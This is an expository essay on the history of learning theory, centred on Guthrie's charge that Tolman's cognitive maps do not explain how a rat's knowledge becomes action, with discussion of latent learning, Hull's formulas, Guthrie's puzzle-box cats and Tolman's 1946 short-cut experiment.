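# The objection that Tolman's cognitive maps leave the rat "buried in thought"

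## What Tolman and the stimulus-response psychologists disagreed about

Edward Tolman (1886–1959), an American psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, held that a rat running through a maze learns where the paths go and what lies at the end of them. He called this knowledge a cognitive map, a term psychologists and neuroscientists still use. In 1935 the American psychologist Edwin Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought". We can use the theory to work out what the rat knows about the maze but not what it will do, because a rat can know where the food is without walking towards it. Any account of behaviour that starts from knowledge faces the same difficulty. Philosophers have to explain how a belief can move a person to act, and engineers whose AI system predicts the results of actions well still have to give it a way to choose one.

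### The maze and the switchboard

The mazes of the 1920s and 1930s were walled alleys, or raised planks without walls, that ran from a start box to a goal box. At intervals the path forked at what psychologists call a choice point, where one branch continued towards the goal and the other was a blind alley. Typically, the experimenter put a hungry rat in the maze once a day, timed the run, counted the blind alleys the rat entered, and let it eat when it reached the food. Over the days both numbers fell, until the rat ran straight to the goal in a few seconds. Nobody disputed this, but Tolman and the stimulus-response psychologists disagreed about what had changed inside the rat.

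Most American psychologists of the time would have answered with some version of stimulus-response theory. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on how animals choose, describes this theory as the bedrock of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. In this theory, learning ties a stimulus directly to a movement, so that the stimulus later triggers the movement. The look and smell of the third fork come to trigger a right turn. The right turn brings the rat to the fourth fork, which triggers a left turn, and so on to the food.

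The theory's supporters disagreed about what strengthens a connection. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism (the doctrine that psychology should study observable behaviour rather than rely on introspection), thought that frequency and recency were enough. A rat that takes a wrong branch must eventually come back and take the right one, so the right turn is both its most frequent and its most recent response at that spot. Edward Thorndike thought the cause was reward. His Law of Effect held that the satisfaction following a movement strengthens the connection that produced it. Clark Hull of Yale later rebuilt the theory in equations, in which reducing a need such as hunger strengthens the connection. Hull wanted to keep purposes and expectations out of psychology. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts that he advised his colleagues to think of an animal as a self-maintaining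 robot, to avoid crediting it with human thoughts. In 1943 Hull compared the brain to an automatic switchboard that routes impulses from the senses to the muscles.

Stimulus-response theory, whatever its faults, can explain why the rat moves, because what the rat learns is a connection between a stimulus and a movement. Given the stimuli at a fork and the strength of each connection, a psychologist can predict which way the rat will turn.

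### What Tolman thought the rat learns

Tolman was a behaviorist too. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted by his colleague Ritchie in *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he recalled his relief as a student at finding in Watson a psychology without introspection. He also shared Watson's dislike of Thorndike's Law of Effect. He complained that in Thorndike's scheme pleasure hits the animal as if "from a squirt gun" after the run is over, and he could not see how a past pleasure could strengthen the particular connections that had happened to fire just before it.

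Watson treated each stimulus and each response as an isolated unit, while Tolman, who had spent time in Germany with the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, thought that a rat in a maze must be learning a layout. Tolman also defined the responses that matter to psychology by what they bring about, whatever muscles carry them out. "Going into the left arm" is a single act whether the rat trots, creeps or limps there. This is a sensible way to describe behaviour, but a theory that mentions such an act does not specify the muscle contractions that perform it.

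Tolman set out his alternative in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). He called its unit of learning a "sign-gestalt-expectation". The animal meets a sign, such as a fork in the path, and expects that a certain act there will lead to something else, such as food. Other psychologists shortened the name to "expectancy", a learned unit of the form "in this situation, this act leads to that result". He distinguished these particular expectations from a "means-end-readiness", a general disposition to treat signs of a certain type as leading to goals of a certain type. The animal carries this disposition from one place to the next. Tolman later complained that hardly any reader had noticed the distinction.

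Goodman explains the theory as one of stimulus-stimulus associations, in which the rat links the sight of the fork to the sight of what follows rather than to a turn of the body. This description helps distinguish the two camps, but Tolman expressly rejected it as too simple. He thought of an expectation as a whole whose parts affect one another, so that a door that has led to food probably looks somewhat different to the animal from one that has led to an electric shock.

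Tolman introduced the cognitive map proper in 1948, in an article that began as a talk to a general audience at Berkeley. He offered a rival to the switchboard picture, writing that the central office in the rat's head is "more like a map control room" than a telephone exchange. In his account, the control room works incoming impulses into a tentative map of routes, paths and relationships instead of passing them straight to the muscles. These maps may be narrow or broad. A strip map holds one path from the animal to the goal. A comprehensive map takes in more of the surroundings, so that an animal put down at a new starting point could still find a suitable route. (The best-known evidence for broad maps, a short-cut experiment of 1946, has replicated poorly, according to Duvelle and Grieves in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*.) A strip map leaves little to settle beyond whether to set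 off. A more comprehensive map is awkward for Tolman because it holds more routes and destinations, and so leaves more work for whatever picks among them.

Scholars disagree about how literally Tolman meant all this. Textbooks usually present the map as a representation stored in the brain and the 1948 article as the start of a new cognitive psychology. The philosopher Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram on paper, for the causes that lie between stimulus and behaviour. He points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps again and in 1959 was still describing his concepts as "merely an aid to thinking" for predicting what an animal would do. *Ambivalent Tolman* similarly treats the modern reading of words like "purpose" and "expectation" as an anachronism that Tolman's loose prose invited.

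Delmore's reading has good textual support, but it doesn't answer Guthrie's objection. If the map is only a device for predicting behaviour, then a map from which no behaviour follows has failed as a device. In *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, the neuroscientist Sharp (2024) reports a related complaint from inside the stimulus-response tradition. The complaint was that defenders of cognitive maps cited flexible and insightful behaviour as evidence for them, but tended to define a cognitive map as the thing that makes such behaviour possible.

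### Latent learning

Tolman's side did have experiments that the other side struggled to explain, and the most famous concern rats that had learned more than they showed. Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, published the first in 1929. He ran rats through a maze with six choice points and, for the first few days, gave some of them no food there, feeding them in their home cages a couple of hours later. Their errors barely fell until he began leaving food in the goal box, and then they dropped almost at once. Blodgett called the learning the rats had done before the food appeared latent learning.

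Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a harder maze of fourteen T-shaped units. Tolman later said he got some of the credit for work that Honzik did. All the rats were hungry, and each made one run a day for 17 days.

| Group | Days 1 to 10 | Days 11 to 17 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | food in the goal box | food in the goal box | fell steadily |
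| Never fed | no food in the maze | no food in the maze | stayed high |
| Fed late | no food in the maze | food in the goal box | high at first, then a sudden drop |

The late group behaved like the never-fed rats until they found food, then caught up with the always-fed rats, which had had ten more days of reward. If each rewarded run strengthens the correct turns a little, the late group should have improved as slowly as the always-fed rats had from day 1. Instead, the rats seem to have learned the layout while wandering about and used it once they had a reason to.

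Accounts of the curves differ in small ways that matter. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of research on memory and training, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) place the improvement on day 11 and call the earlier performance "stagnant". The caption to Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent Learning* puts the drop in errors on day 12. The later date makes more sense, since food first found at the end of the eleventh run could not improve a rat's performance until the twelfth. According to the same caption, the rats that were never fed also improved slightly. Something may therefore have been rewarding them, and getting out of the maze is an obvious possibility.

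This is one reason to be careful with the usual conclusion that the experiment proved reward unnecessary for learning. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found this conclusion stated as beyond doubt, along with the claims that behavioral theories could not account for the results, that the cognitive map is therefore the only explanation left, and that the map needs no further defence. These books present B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist of the next generation, as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reward necessary for learning, which Jensen also counts as an error.

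Jensen's criticism weakens the claim that a map is the only possible explanation. It does much less to weaken the more modest conclusion that something changed in those rats over the first ten days that their behaviour did not show, and Guthrie's objection depends only on that conclusion. Later work supports it. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a 1949 study by John Seward in which half an hour of free exploration was enough for latent learning, and rats that had explored for longer had learned more. They also describe a 1954 experiment in which children, some only three years old, searched among various objects for a key that opened a box. When the experimenter afterwards asked for one of the other objects, the children found it faster if it had been in the place they had searched, although nobody had told them to remember it.

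Psychologists came to describe this difference as one between learning and performance. Learning is what an animal has come to know, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Tolman was not the only one to make this distinction. Soderstrom and Bjork note that Hull separated the strength of a habit from the momentary tendency to carry it out, and that Skinner and Guthrie made their own distinctions.

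The two camps differ on how much has to happen between learning and action. In Hull's theory, a rat's tendency to act at a given moment depends on habit strength and on drive, the push that comes from a need such as hunger. A rat with a strong habit of turning left may sit still until it is hungry, and then it turns left. Drive supplies the force, but the habit already specifies the direction. In Tolman's theory, the rat learns a set of facts, and adding drive to those facts doesn't specify what the rat will do. If the rat can go ten days without using what it knows, something has to determine when it will use that knowledge and for what. The gap from knowledge to action is whatever remains to be explained once a theory has specified what an agent knows.

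### A rat at a T-junction

The gap is easiest to see with a single choice point. A rat has explored a small maze shaped like a T and has learned that the left arm leads to food and the right arm to water. It now stands at the junction. Written out in full, its map contains something like this:

- This place is the junction.
- Turning left here leads into the left arm.
- Turning right here leads into the right arm.
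- There is food at the end of the left arm.
- There is water at the end of the right arm.

Every line in the list is true and useful, but none is an instruction to go left. Two lines only describe what would happen if the rat turned left or right. The list supports a right turn just as much as a left one, and it is also compatible with the rat going to sleep.

The natural reply, that the rat goes left because it is hungry, leaves out a step that nobody has yet described. Hunger is a condition of the rat and does not appear on the map. Adding more knowledge to the map does not supply the missing step. "Food relieves hunger", or even "a hungry rat that turns left here will soon feel better", would only be another fact of the same kind.

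Kenneth Spence, a leading stimulus-response theorist, and Ronald Lippitt ran nearly this experiment at the University of Iowa. In Tolman's account, they trained rats in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before every session. They ran because each run ended with a move to a cage with other rats in it, and over seven days they visited both sides equally often. Then the experimenters made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

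All the rats had had the same training and presumably had the same map, so the map cannot explain why they went different ways. A simple stimulus-response account does not easily explain this either, because during training neither turn had brought more reward than the other and no rat had been hungry or thirsty in the maze. The result favours Tolman on what the rats had learned, but it leaves open how a hungry rat gets from knowing that food is on the left to turning left.

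Tolman wrote in 1948 that the map "finally determines what responses, if any, the animal will finally release". The five lines above do not determine any response. Guthrie had already remarked in 1937 that Tolman had to add a separate principle to arrive at any actual movement.

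## Guthrie's charge, 1935 to 1952

Guthrie made the charge in *The Psychology of Learning*, a textbook he published in 1935 and revised in 1952. He complained that in Tolman's theory a sign may lead a rat to realise, judge or suppose something, but does not lead it to act. "Tolman has neglected to predict what the rat will do," he wrote. Guthrie argued that even if the rat gets to the food, Tolman's theory has not explained why. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram reproduced the passage in *Images and Plans*, the first chapter of their 1960 book, because they thought nobody had yet answered it adequately.

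The line is Guthrie's, but popular accounts sometimes attribute it to Hull, a prominent rival of Tolman's. Psychology Wiki, for instance, describes two of Tolman's later papers as answers to Hull's charge that Tolman had left the rat buried in thought. The difference matters because Hull's own theory came to include something very like an expectation, and he needed a special device to get movement out of it. Guthrie thought his own theory needed no such device.

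The worry is older than both Tolman's and Guthrie's theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, Thorndike argued in 1898 that an animal must associate a sense impression with an impulse to act, because ideas alone do not produce action.

### Prediction, mechanism and regress

Guthrie's few sentences raise more than one difficulty, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. In the earlier example, the hungry rat at the T-junction knows that food is on the left and water is on the right.

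The prediction question is whether a psychologist who has the theory and knows everything on the rat's map can work out which way the rat will turn. The map alone is not enough, but it would be enough with one added rule, that a hungry animal takes the path it expects to lead to food. The psychologist can then predict a left turn. The rule has some content because the prediction could be wrong, for example if the rat is afraid of the left arm.

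The mechanism question is about what happens inside the rat. The psychologist applies the rule by looking at the map, noting the hunger and working out the turn. The rat has no psychologist inside it to do this, so some process in its nervous system must combine the hunger with the knowledge that food is on the left and make certain leg muscles contract. A rule can predict the turn perfectly without describing this process, just as someone can predict the next high tide from a table of past tides without knowing about the moon.

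Trying to supply the missing process can lead to a regress. If some part of the rat consults the map, notices the hunger and decides to go left, that part has to understand the map, want the food and get from the two to an action. But we were trying to explain how the whole rat does these things. If the part needs a chooser of its own, the explanation never ends. (The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar regress famous in 1949.) A theorist can stop the regress only with a step that requires no understanding, such as one signal being stronger than another.

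Guthrie stated the first of these difficulties and came close to stating the second when he wrote that signs do not bring about action. He did not state the regress, though the picture of a rat lost in thought at a fork readily suggests it.

### A theory in which the rat learns movements

Guthrie believed that his own theory left no gap between learning and action, because what the animal learns is already a movement. Appalachian State University's *Guthrie's Learning Principle* gives his 1952 principle that when a combination of stimuli that has accompanied a movement recurs, that movement will tend to follow. Guthrie pointed out that the principle does not mention reinforcement or pleasant effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1959 he had shortened it to "What is being noticed becomes a signal for what is being done."

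Psychologists call this contiguity theory, because the stimulus and the movement only have to occur together. One occasion is enough. In *Psychological Facts and Psychological Theory*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Guthrie (1946) blamed the smooth learning curves in the journals on experimenters who counted errors and timed runs instead of watching the animal. He pointed out that nerves run to the muscles, not to the lever of the box. A skill such as running a maze improves gradually because it consists of many movements, each attached to different stimuli and each learned on a single occasion.

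Guthrie illustrated the unusual role of reward in his theory with a cat that had caught its foot in a swinging kitchen door at mealtime. The cat limped about crying, and its owner checked that no bones were broken and then gave it dinner. From then on the cat limped whenever it came into the kitchen before a meal, and nowhere else. In Guthrie's view, the dinner preserved the limp by ending the situation of being hungry in the kitchen before the cat could attach a new movement to it, rather than by strengthening the limp. Guthrie admitted that a story with one witness was not a fact by his own standards, but it shows how he thought an animal could learn something useless.

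In Guthrie's theory, a rat at the T-junction turns left if it turned left the last time the place looked, smelled and felt the same. Hunger is one more stimulus, from inside the body. The mechanism is a connection between senses and muscles that works without being consulted. However, Guthrie wrote only that the movement will "tend" to follow, and he allowed that stimuli for rival movements may be active at the same moment and may prevent it. To predict the turn, we would need to know which stimuli are acting on the rat and what it last did in the presence of each.

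### The rat and the string

Tolman and Guthrie debated these issues over one small experiment. In 1937 Tolman published an article on rats that had learned to pull in a pan of food by a string, drawing on an experiment by McCulloch and his own observations. He thought that conditioning could not explain the pulling. As he understood the conditioning account, food is the original stimulus, eating is the original response, and the string comes to substitute for the food. The rat should therefore respond to the string by eating, or by doing something close to eating, but it pulls the string instead.

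Later that year, Guthrie's *Tolman on Associative Learning* offered a different analysis, which began with what an untrained rat already does. A hungry rat eats from a pan in front of it. If the experimenter gently moves the pan while the rat has a foot on the edge, the rat pulls back. If the pan slides further, the rat scrabbles after it and catches the string in its mouth or paw. It will also pick up a string smeared with food and seize one that jiggles. But it won't use a plain, motionless string to bring in a pan that is out of reach.

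The experimenter trains the rat in stages, drawing the pan away slightly while the rat is eating, then further, until the rat is pulling it in from 50 centimetres. In Guthrie's account, the jiggling, smearing and tugging are only ways to get the rat to pull while it is hungry and can see the string, and once it has pulled in that situation, it will pull there again without them.

The food then protects the habit, much as the dinner protected the limp. If the string were so long that the rat tired and wandered off, it would do something else in sight of the string, and the new movement would replace the pulling. A rat that eats its fill is no longer hungry, so nothing it does next can become attached to the combination of hunger and string. When that combination returns, perhaps weeks later, the rat pulls. A rat that gets only a nibble begins to salivate and chew, and some of this may survive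 to the next trial, so that it pulls "with a set to eat". Guthrie meant only saliva and jaw movements by a set. He had no objection to Tolman calling that an expectation, as long as nobody credited the rat with language.

Guthrie did object to the next step in Tolman's account. Tolman needed a further principle to explain why a rat that expects food to follow the string moves at all. The principle is that a properly motivated animal tends to behave towards the nearer object in whatever way lets it reach or avoid the more distant one. Guthrie claimed that his own description directly predicts that the rat will pull the string.

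This complaint is fairer than the one in the textbook, but weaker. With the extra principle, Tolman does predict that the hungry rat will pull, and there is nothing wrong with a theory that needs two laws. The second law is weak, though, because "the way to get to" the food is another act that Tolman defines by its result, and the law does not describe how the rat finds a movement that produces that result. Nor does it describe what hunger does, beyond the phrase "given the proper motivation."

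*A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, which Tolman published in 1938, is barely two pages long and strikingly friendly. Tolman agreed with much of the criticism and thanked Guthrie for the correction about conditioning, but complained that Guthrie had claimed the phrase "associative learning" for his own version of it. He then raised latent learning, which is a problem for Guthrie because the rats learn the correct turns without making them appreciably more often than the wrong ones. Tolman suspected, though, that Guthrie did not believe the results.

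Tolman and Guthrie disagreed about the order of events when a rat learns to pull a string. From watching the animals, Tolman felt that at its first successful pull the rat had only just formed the expectation, and pulled because of it. Guthrie held that the pulling must come first, because a rat can learn only a movement it has made. Tolman conceded that his impression was "pretty awful anthropomorphism", and added in a footnote that an expectation needs neither words nor consciousness. Guthrie had also teased him that his list of the kinds of learning seemed to apply only to "very nice and very wise people". Tolman accepted that animals learn a lot of stupid things, but replied that if psychology must have a single principle, it would be easier to treat dumb conditioning as a poor sort of expectation than to build expectations out of conditioning.

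He did not address the point about the extra principle. When he said that the rat pulls because it has the expectation, he was only asserting the step that Guthrie wanted explained.

### How Hull and Spence made an expectation move the rat

Guthrie's chewing, salivating rat closely resembles a device that Hull had proposed in the early 1930s and that Spence later made central to his own theory. They called it the fractional anticipatory goal response. Hull needed something of the kind because of how he calculated the strength of a response. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, his list of principles as they stood in 1949, gave the formula

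E = D × V × K × J × H

Here E is the momentary tendency to make a particular response, and D is drive. V depends on the intensity of the stimulus, K on the amount of food given as reward, and J on the delay before the reward arrived. H is habit strength, which rises towards 1 as rewarded trials accumulate. When an animal has several incompatible tendencies, only the strongest at that instant produces a response, provided it exceeds a threshold. Nothing inside the rat has to compare them and decide, so Hull had a good answer to the regress question.

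However, the formula does not explain why a hungry rat and a thirsty rat go different ways. Suppose the habit of turning left has a strength of 0.6, the habit of turning right has 0.5, and V, K and J are all 1. With a drive of 2, the tendencies to turn left and right are 1.2 and 1.0, and with a drive of 10 they are 6 and 5. The tendency to turn left is stronger each time, because drive multiplies both habits equally. Hull also held that each need produces its own stimulus, which can become attached to a turn. But the rats that Spence and Lippitt trained in the Y-shaped maze had never been hungry or thirsty there, so neither stimulus could have become attached to either turn.

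The anticipatory response fills this gap. A rat needs food to bite and swallow, but it can salivate and make small movements of its tongue and jaw while it runs. These are the "fractional" part of eating. The sights and smells near the food come to trigger them, and then so do those further back, until they occur at the fork. The wet mouth and moving jaw produce sensations, which are stimuli, so Hull could connect them to a turn just as he would connect a light or a bell. Spence also supposed that the anticipatory response invigorates whatever approach the rat has begun.

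According to this explanation, hunger strengthens the eating fraction in the Y-shaped maze because hunger has accompanied eating throughout the rat's life. When the hungry rat faces the left arm, its hunger and the look of the arm together call up much salivating and chewing, which strengthens the movement towards the left. When it faces the right arm, it makes only a feeble drinking response, because it isn't thirsty. The tendency to turn left is therefore stronger, and the rat turns left. For a thirsty rat, everything is reversed. Since the rats were full during training, the explanation must also assume that the sight of food alone makes even a full rat chew a little.

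Hull may have readmitted the expectation that he wanted to keep out of psychology. The anticipatory chewing occurs because the left arm has led to food, prepares the rat for food that is not there yet, and helps take the rat to it. Tolman wanted an expectation to do the same things. Hull could still fairly deny that the chewing involves any knowledge, as long as it is real chewing, because it then acts on the rat as any other stimulus does, and nothing has to understand it.

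Real chewing can carry only limited information, though. It may mark the left arm as a place for food, but it could hardly specify a detour around a new barrier. It also has to occur at the right time. In 1967 Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed experiments that had recorded conditioned responses such as salivation while animals worked for a reward, and found no dependable relation between those responses and the animals' work. A defender of the device can reply that the response takes place in the brain and need not be observable. But a hidden state that stands for the coming food and moves the animal towards it is an expectancy, and Guthrie could have asked how it produces the movement.

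### Guthrie's own cats

Over two winters before the Second World War, Guthrie and his colleague George Horton watched between fifty and sixty cats make about eight hundred escapes from a puzzle box. *Cats in a puzzle box* (Guthrie and Horton, 1938), a silent film of the work, shows a box with a transparent wall and an upright pole. When a cat pushed the pole, a door opened and the cat could reach food. Guthrie and Horton photographed each cat's posture at the moment of release.

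In the pictures, one cat backed into the pole, another pawed it, and a third rolled against it by accident. According to Guthrie, one could bet heavily that a cat would repeat its movement soon after going back into the box. Some long routines disappeared for many trials and then returned in full detail. The successful movement appeared suddenly and complete rather than improving by degrees, and the cats got faster mainly by dropping the routines that had left them in the box. Guthrie expected this pattern if animals learn movements in a single trial.

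In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard concluded in *Science* that the movement Guthrie and Horton's cats had supposedly learned was largely a greeting, which cats make without training. Cats greet people nearby by rubbing against upright objects, and Guthrie and Horton had tested their cats with an upright pole and people watching. Some later psychologists treated the matter as a joke at Guthrie's expense.

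A Japanese experiment supports them, though less firmly than its conclusion suggests. Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, put four cats in a cage with a slender rod. One often rubbed the rod when an observer was present but did not when the observer was away. Another pawed at the rod playfully and did most of its rubbing on the front wall. Both tended to move to stay close to the observer, while the other two sat still in a back corner. The researchers called the rubbing innate and thought that much depended on a cat's affection for the observer. Only one cat rubbed the rod often, which is weak evidence for those conclusions, but it is enough to show that a cat can rub a pole for reasons unrelated to escape.

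Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, defends Guthrie and Horton. Each cat rubbed in its own way. More importantly, in many trials the cat opened the door by breaking a beam of light, which it could not rub against, and each cat still tended to repeat its own posture. Lewis argues that the critics mistook the purpose of the work, which was to show that cats repeat their movements in detail, not that they learn to rub.

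The defence supports the finding that cats repeat their movements more than it supports the theory. A cat with its own style of greeting would greet the pole that way every time, whether or not it had learned anything in the box, so the trials with the pole cannot show that one escape fixed the movement. The trials with the light beam are much better evidence, but even those photographs don't show why the cats repeat themselves.

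### Predicting an act from the last one

Guthrie, who accused Tolman of failing to predict, also described how well he himself could predict behavior. He reported that much of the time he and Horton could tell what a given cat would do next because they had seen it go through the same routine before. Watching other cats helped them only in the most general terms. He thought it would be absurd to compare these predictions with predictions made on some other basis, since he knew of no other basis.

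These are real predictions, but a good observer with no theory could make most of them by assuming the cat will do what it did last time. They also don't cover the cases that interested Tolman, where an animal does something it has not done before in that situation. And when a cat breaks its routine, Guthrie can always suppose that the stimuli changed. He wrote in the 1937 paper that it is impossible to list all the stimuli that contribute to a response. Unless someone can identify the stimuli before the animal moves, the theory is compatible with whatever it does and can only describe the behavior afterward.

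Hull's equations were much more definite, at least on paper. He specified, for instance, that hunger drive peaks after about 59 hours without food. But he also held that the tendency to respond varies randomly from moment to moment, and that the constants in his laws differ between species, between individuals, and within one individual over time. A psychologist would therefore have to measure the constants for a particular rat before predicting which way it will turn.

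A computer program allows a stricter test of Guthrie's principle, because the programmer has to define every stimulus in advance. Lewis wrote one in which an imaginary cat moves about a 20-by-20 grid looking for an exit. Each square counts as a stimulus. On a new square the cat moves at random, and on a familiar one it repeats the move it made there last time. The program uses only Guthrie's principle, and it fails because the cat almost always ends up walking in a circle forever.

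Lewis then had the cat make a random move 5 per cent of the time on familiar squares, which eventually breaks any circle. The median cat needed about 19,000 moves for its first escape and only a few hundred for later ones, so Guthrie was right that an animal could improve enormously in one trial without reward. But the cats never settled on the shortest route, which took 34 moves. Guthrie also thought their last few moves before escaping should be especially well preserved, but they were not, because escape protects a movement only until the experimenter puts the cat back in the box.

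To get the cats onto the shortest route, Lewis had to drop the random moves and add two operations. One gives the cat a chance to replace a stored move that would send it straight back where it came from. The other may reverse the order of two moves, so that if the cat has gone east and then south, the program stores south and then east. With these additions, the median cat took the shortest possible route from the eleventh escape on. The program still has no reward and no map of the whole cage. But the second operation works only because both orders lead to the same square, and it can store a move for a square the cat has never visited. Guthrie's principle does not allow for that, since an animal can attach a movement to a place only by making it there. Lewis acknowledges that finding efficient routes seems to require some representation of the geometry of the space, which is a small part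 of what Tolman meant by a map.

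## Tolman's answers and the formal theory of expectancy, 1937 to 1959

Tolman did not defend his extra principle in his reply to Guthrie, but he was already working on a fuller account of how a rat chooses. In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association in September 1937, he tried to list everything that affects which way a rat turns at a fork. He kept revising this account for the next two decades.

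### Six variables and an unknown function

Tolman published the address as *The determiners of behavior at a choice point* (1938). He wanted to predict what share of a rat's turns at a given choice point go left. An experimenter can change many things that affect this share, such as how long the rat has gone without food and how often it has run the maze. Tolman supposed that each acts through something inside the rat, which he called an intervening variable. He chose six of these variables. *Edward Tolman*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Texas at El Paso, explains them one by one.

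| Intervening variable | What the experimenter changes | At the T-junction |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | time since the rat last ate | how hungry it is |
| Appetite | the kind of goal on offer | how strongly it is drawn to this particular food |
| Differentiation | the stimuli at the fork | how well it can tell the arms apart |
| Motor skill | the movements the maze requires | how well it can run and turn |
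| Hypothesis | earlier runs and their results | its expectation that left leads to food |
| Bias | the turns before and after the fork | a pull to one side, whatever lies there |

The theory is then a single equation:

share of left turns = f(demand, appetite, differentiation, motor skill, hypothesis, bias)

This improves on the 1937 principle, which mentioned motivation only as a proviso. Hunger now has its own place in the theory, next to what the rat knows. But the theory's predictions depend on f. Suppose the rat expects food on the left but has a bias to the right, because the path has just bent left and rats tend to alternate their turns. A moderately hungry rat might go either way. We could predict its turn only if f specified how much demand it takes for the hypothesis to outweigh the bias.

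Tolman did not know f, and he was cheerful about it. He proposed to work out rules by imagining what he would do if he were a rat with a certain demand, a certain appetite and so on. He planned to restate the rules later in respectable terms such as "vector" and "valence", borrowed from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. This is a harmless way to get ideas, but it illustrates Guthrie's complaint well, because until somebody finds the rules, Tolman has to imagine how the rat's hunger and knowledge combine to produce a turn.

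### A paper animal that hesitates

In 1939 Tolman designed an imaginary animal whose own mechanism made it turn. He drew this "schematic sowbug" (a sowbug is a woodlouse) with arrows representing its tendencies to move. The bug has a light-sensitive surface around its front. A light on its left excites the left side more than the right, and the difference turns the bug until it faces the light. Hunger makes it turn more strongly. Other arrows represent its tendency to move forward, and their length depends on how strongly the bug holds the hypothesis that going towards a stimulus of this kind leads to food.

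Tolman wanted the sowbug to explain why rats hesitate at a choice point. They often stop and look from one path to the other several times before they run, a habit that the psychologist Karl Muenzinger had named vicarious trial and error. Suppose the sowbug is in front of a white door and a black door, with food behind the white one. It turns to face the white door. If the forward push is too weak to move it, the black door, now off to one side, makes it turn that way. Early in training it may turn back and forth several times. Once experience has strengthened the forward push toward the white door, it runs as soon as it faces that door.

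He used the drawing to predict when real rats would hesitate, and then tested them on doors of different shades. The rats looked back and forth most at about the time they were learning which door to choose. They also did it more when the doors were easy to tell apart, whereas people usually hesitate more over a difficult comparison. (Neuroscientists later recorded from the brains of rats that were hesitating in this way.)

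The roboticists Endo and Arkin (2000), in *Implementing Tolman's Schematic Sowbug*, treat the design as behaviour-based robotics sixty years early, in which simple routines link sensors to motors without a central plan. This fairly describes the design's strength, since nothing in the sowbug has to understand the doors or decide between them. It moves when one push is stronger than another. Tolman had therefore answered the regress question and, for this imaginary animal, the mechanism question too.

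The sowbug responds only to what is in front of it, but a rat at the T-junction cannot see the food or the water and has to use what it remembers about the ends of the arms. By 1939 Tolman had a map and a mechanism for movement, but the mechanism could not use the map to produce a movement.

### Writing the response into the word "expects"

After the war, Tolman tried a different approach with his Berkeley colleagues Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), they admitted that nobody had stated the expectancy theory precisely, and that most statements of it sounded little different from stimulus-response theory. They set out to define the sentence "This rat expects food at location L."

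They began with the definition they thought earlier accounts had taken for granted. An experimenter has kept a rat without food for more than twelve hours, has trained it on a certain path, and now puts it on that path. Under this definition, the rat expects food at location L if and only if it runs down the path.

They spelled this out and then rejected it. A stimulus-response theorist also believes that training gives a hungry rat a tendency to run down the path it has practised. If "expects" means no more than that, the two sides disagree only over words, with one using "signs" and "expectations" for what the other calls "stimuli" and "response-tendencies".

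In their new definition, the experimenter blocks the practised path and offers the hungry rat several others, one of which points straight at L. The rat expects food at L if it runs down the path that points there, and otherwise does not.

This definition suits Tolman's purposes better, because a rat that had learned only a series of turns would have no reason to pick the direct path. It also seems to answer Guthrie's charge, because it defines the rat's expectation by how the rat acts. A hungry rat that expects food at L will take the direct path when its usual one is blocked, because otherwise we would not say that it expects food at L.

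It has disappeared only because Tolman and his colleagues defined the word to include the response. If we ask why a rat took the direct path, the answer "because it expects food at L" now means only that it is the sort of rat that takes the direct path. In a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner similarly argued that if we explain an animal's behaviour by its expecting food, the original task merely "becomes the task of accounting for expectancy".

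A defender could reply that physicists define things in this way, a comparison Tolman and colleagues made themselves, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A physicist needs to define "x has an electric charge" but not "x is an electric charge", so a psychologist can define "this rat expects food at L" without identifying some object in the rat as the expectation. This is reasonable as a point about definitions, but physicists also have a law that specifies the force between charges, and so how a charged body will move, and Guthrie was asking for a law of that kind.

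The definition also rules out a plain case of an animal knowing something without acting on it, a possibility Tolman needed and had insisted on for years. A hungry rat that has eaten at L every day might sit still because it is frightened of the new path that points there. Most people would say it expects food at L but is too scared to go, whereas under the 1946 definition it does not expect food there.

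Tolman and his colleagues saw part of the difficulty. They discussed someone who reads and believes a sign with the words "There is bread in the kitchen". A reader who is not hungry may not respond at all, but they thought it would be absurd to conclude that the reader has no expectation, so they included hunger among the conditions in their definition. Fear, fatigue, curiosity and a wish to get back to the usual path can also affect behavior, and the definition mentions none of them. A complete list of conditions would be a theory of how knowledge leads to action, which Tolman lacked.

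I think Tolman and his colleagues conceded the charge itself in their 1946 answer, but the concession was useful because it forced them to name a result that their theory predicts and a simple habit theory does not.

### Fifty-six rats and a blocked path

Tolman and colleagues tested whether any rats fit the new definition, using 56 female rats. Each rat crossed a round table three feet wide, entered a walled alley on the far side, and followed a path that turned left, then right, then right again before a long straight run to the food. A lamp behind the food box was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and the food box, and attached twelve six-foot paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

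Three rats refused to choose. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance. Only five took either of the paths next to it. Before choosing, the rats behaved much as the phrase "buried in thought" suggests. They went back to the blocked alley, circled the table and tried the first foot or so of several paths, and on average they took almost three and a half minutes to commit themselves.

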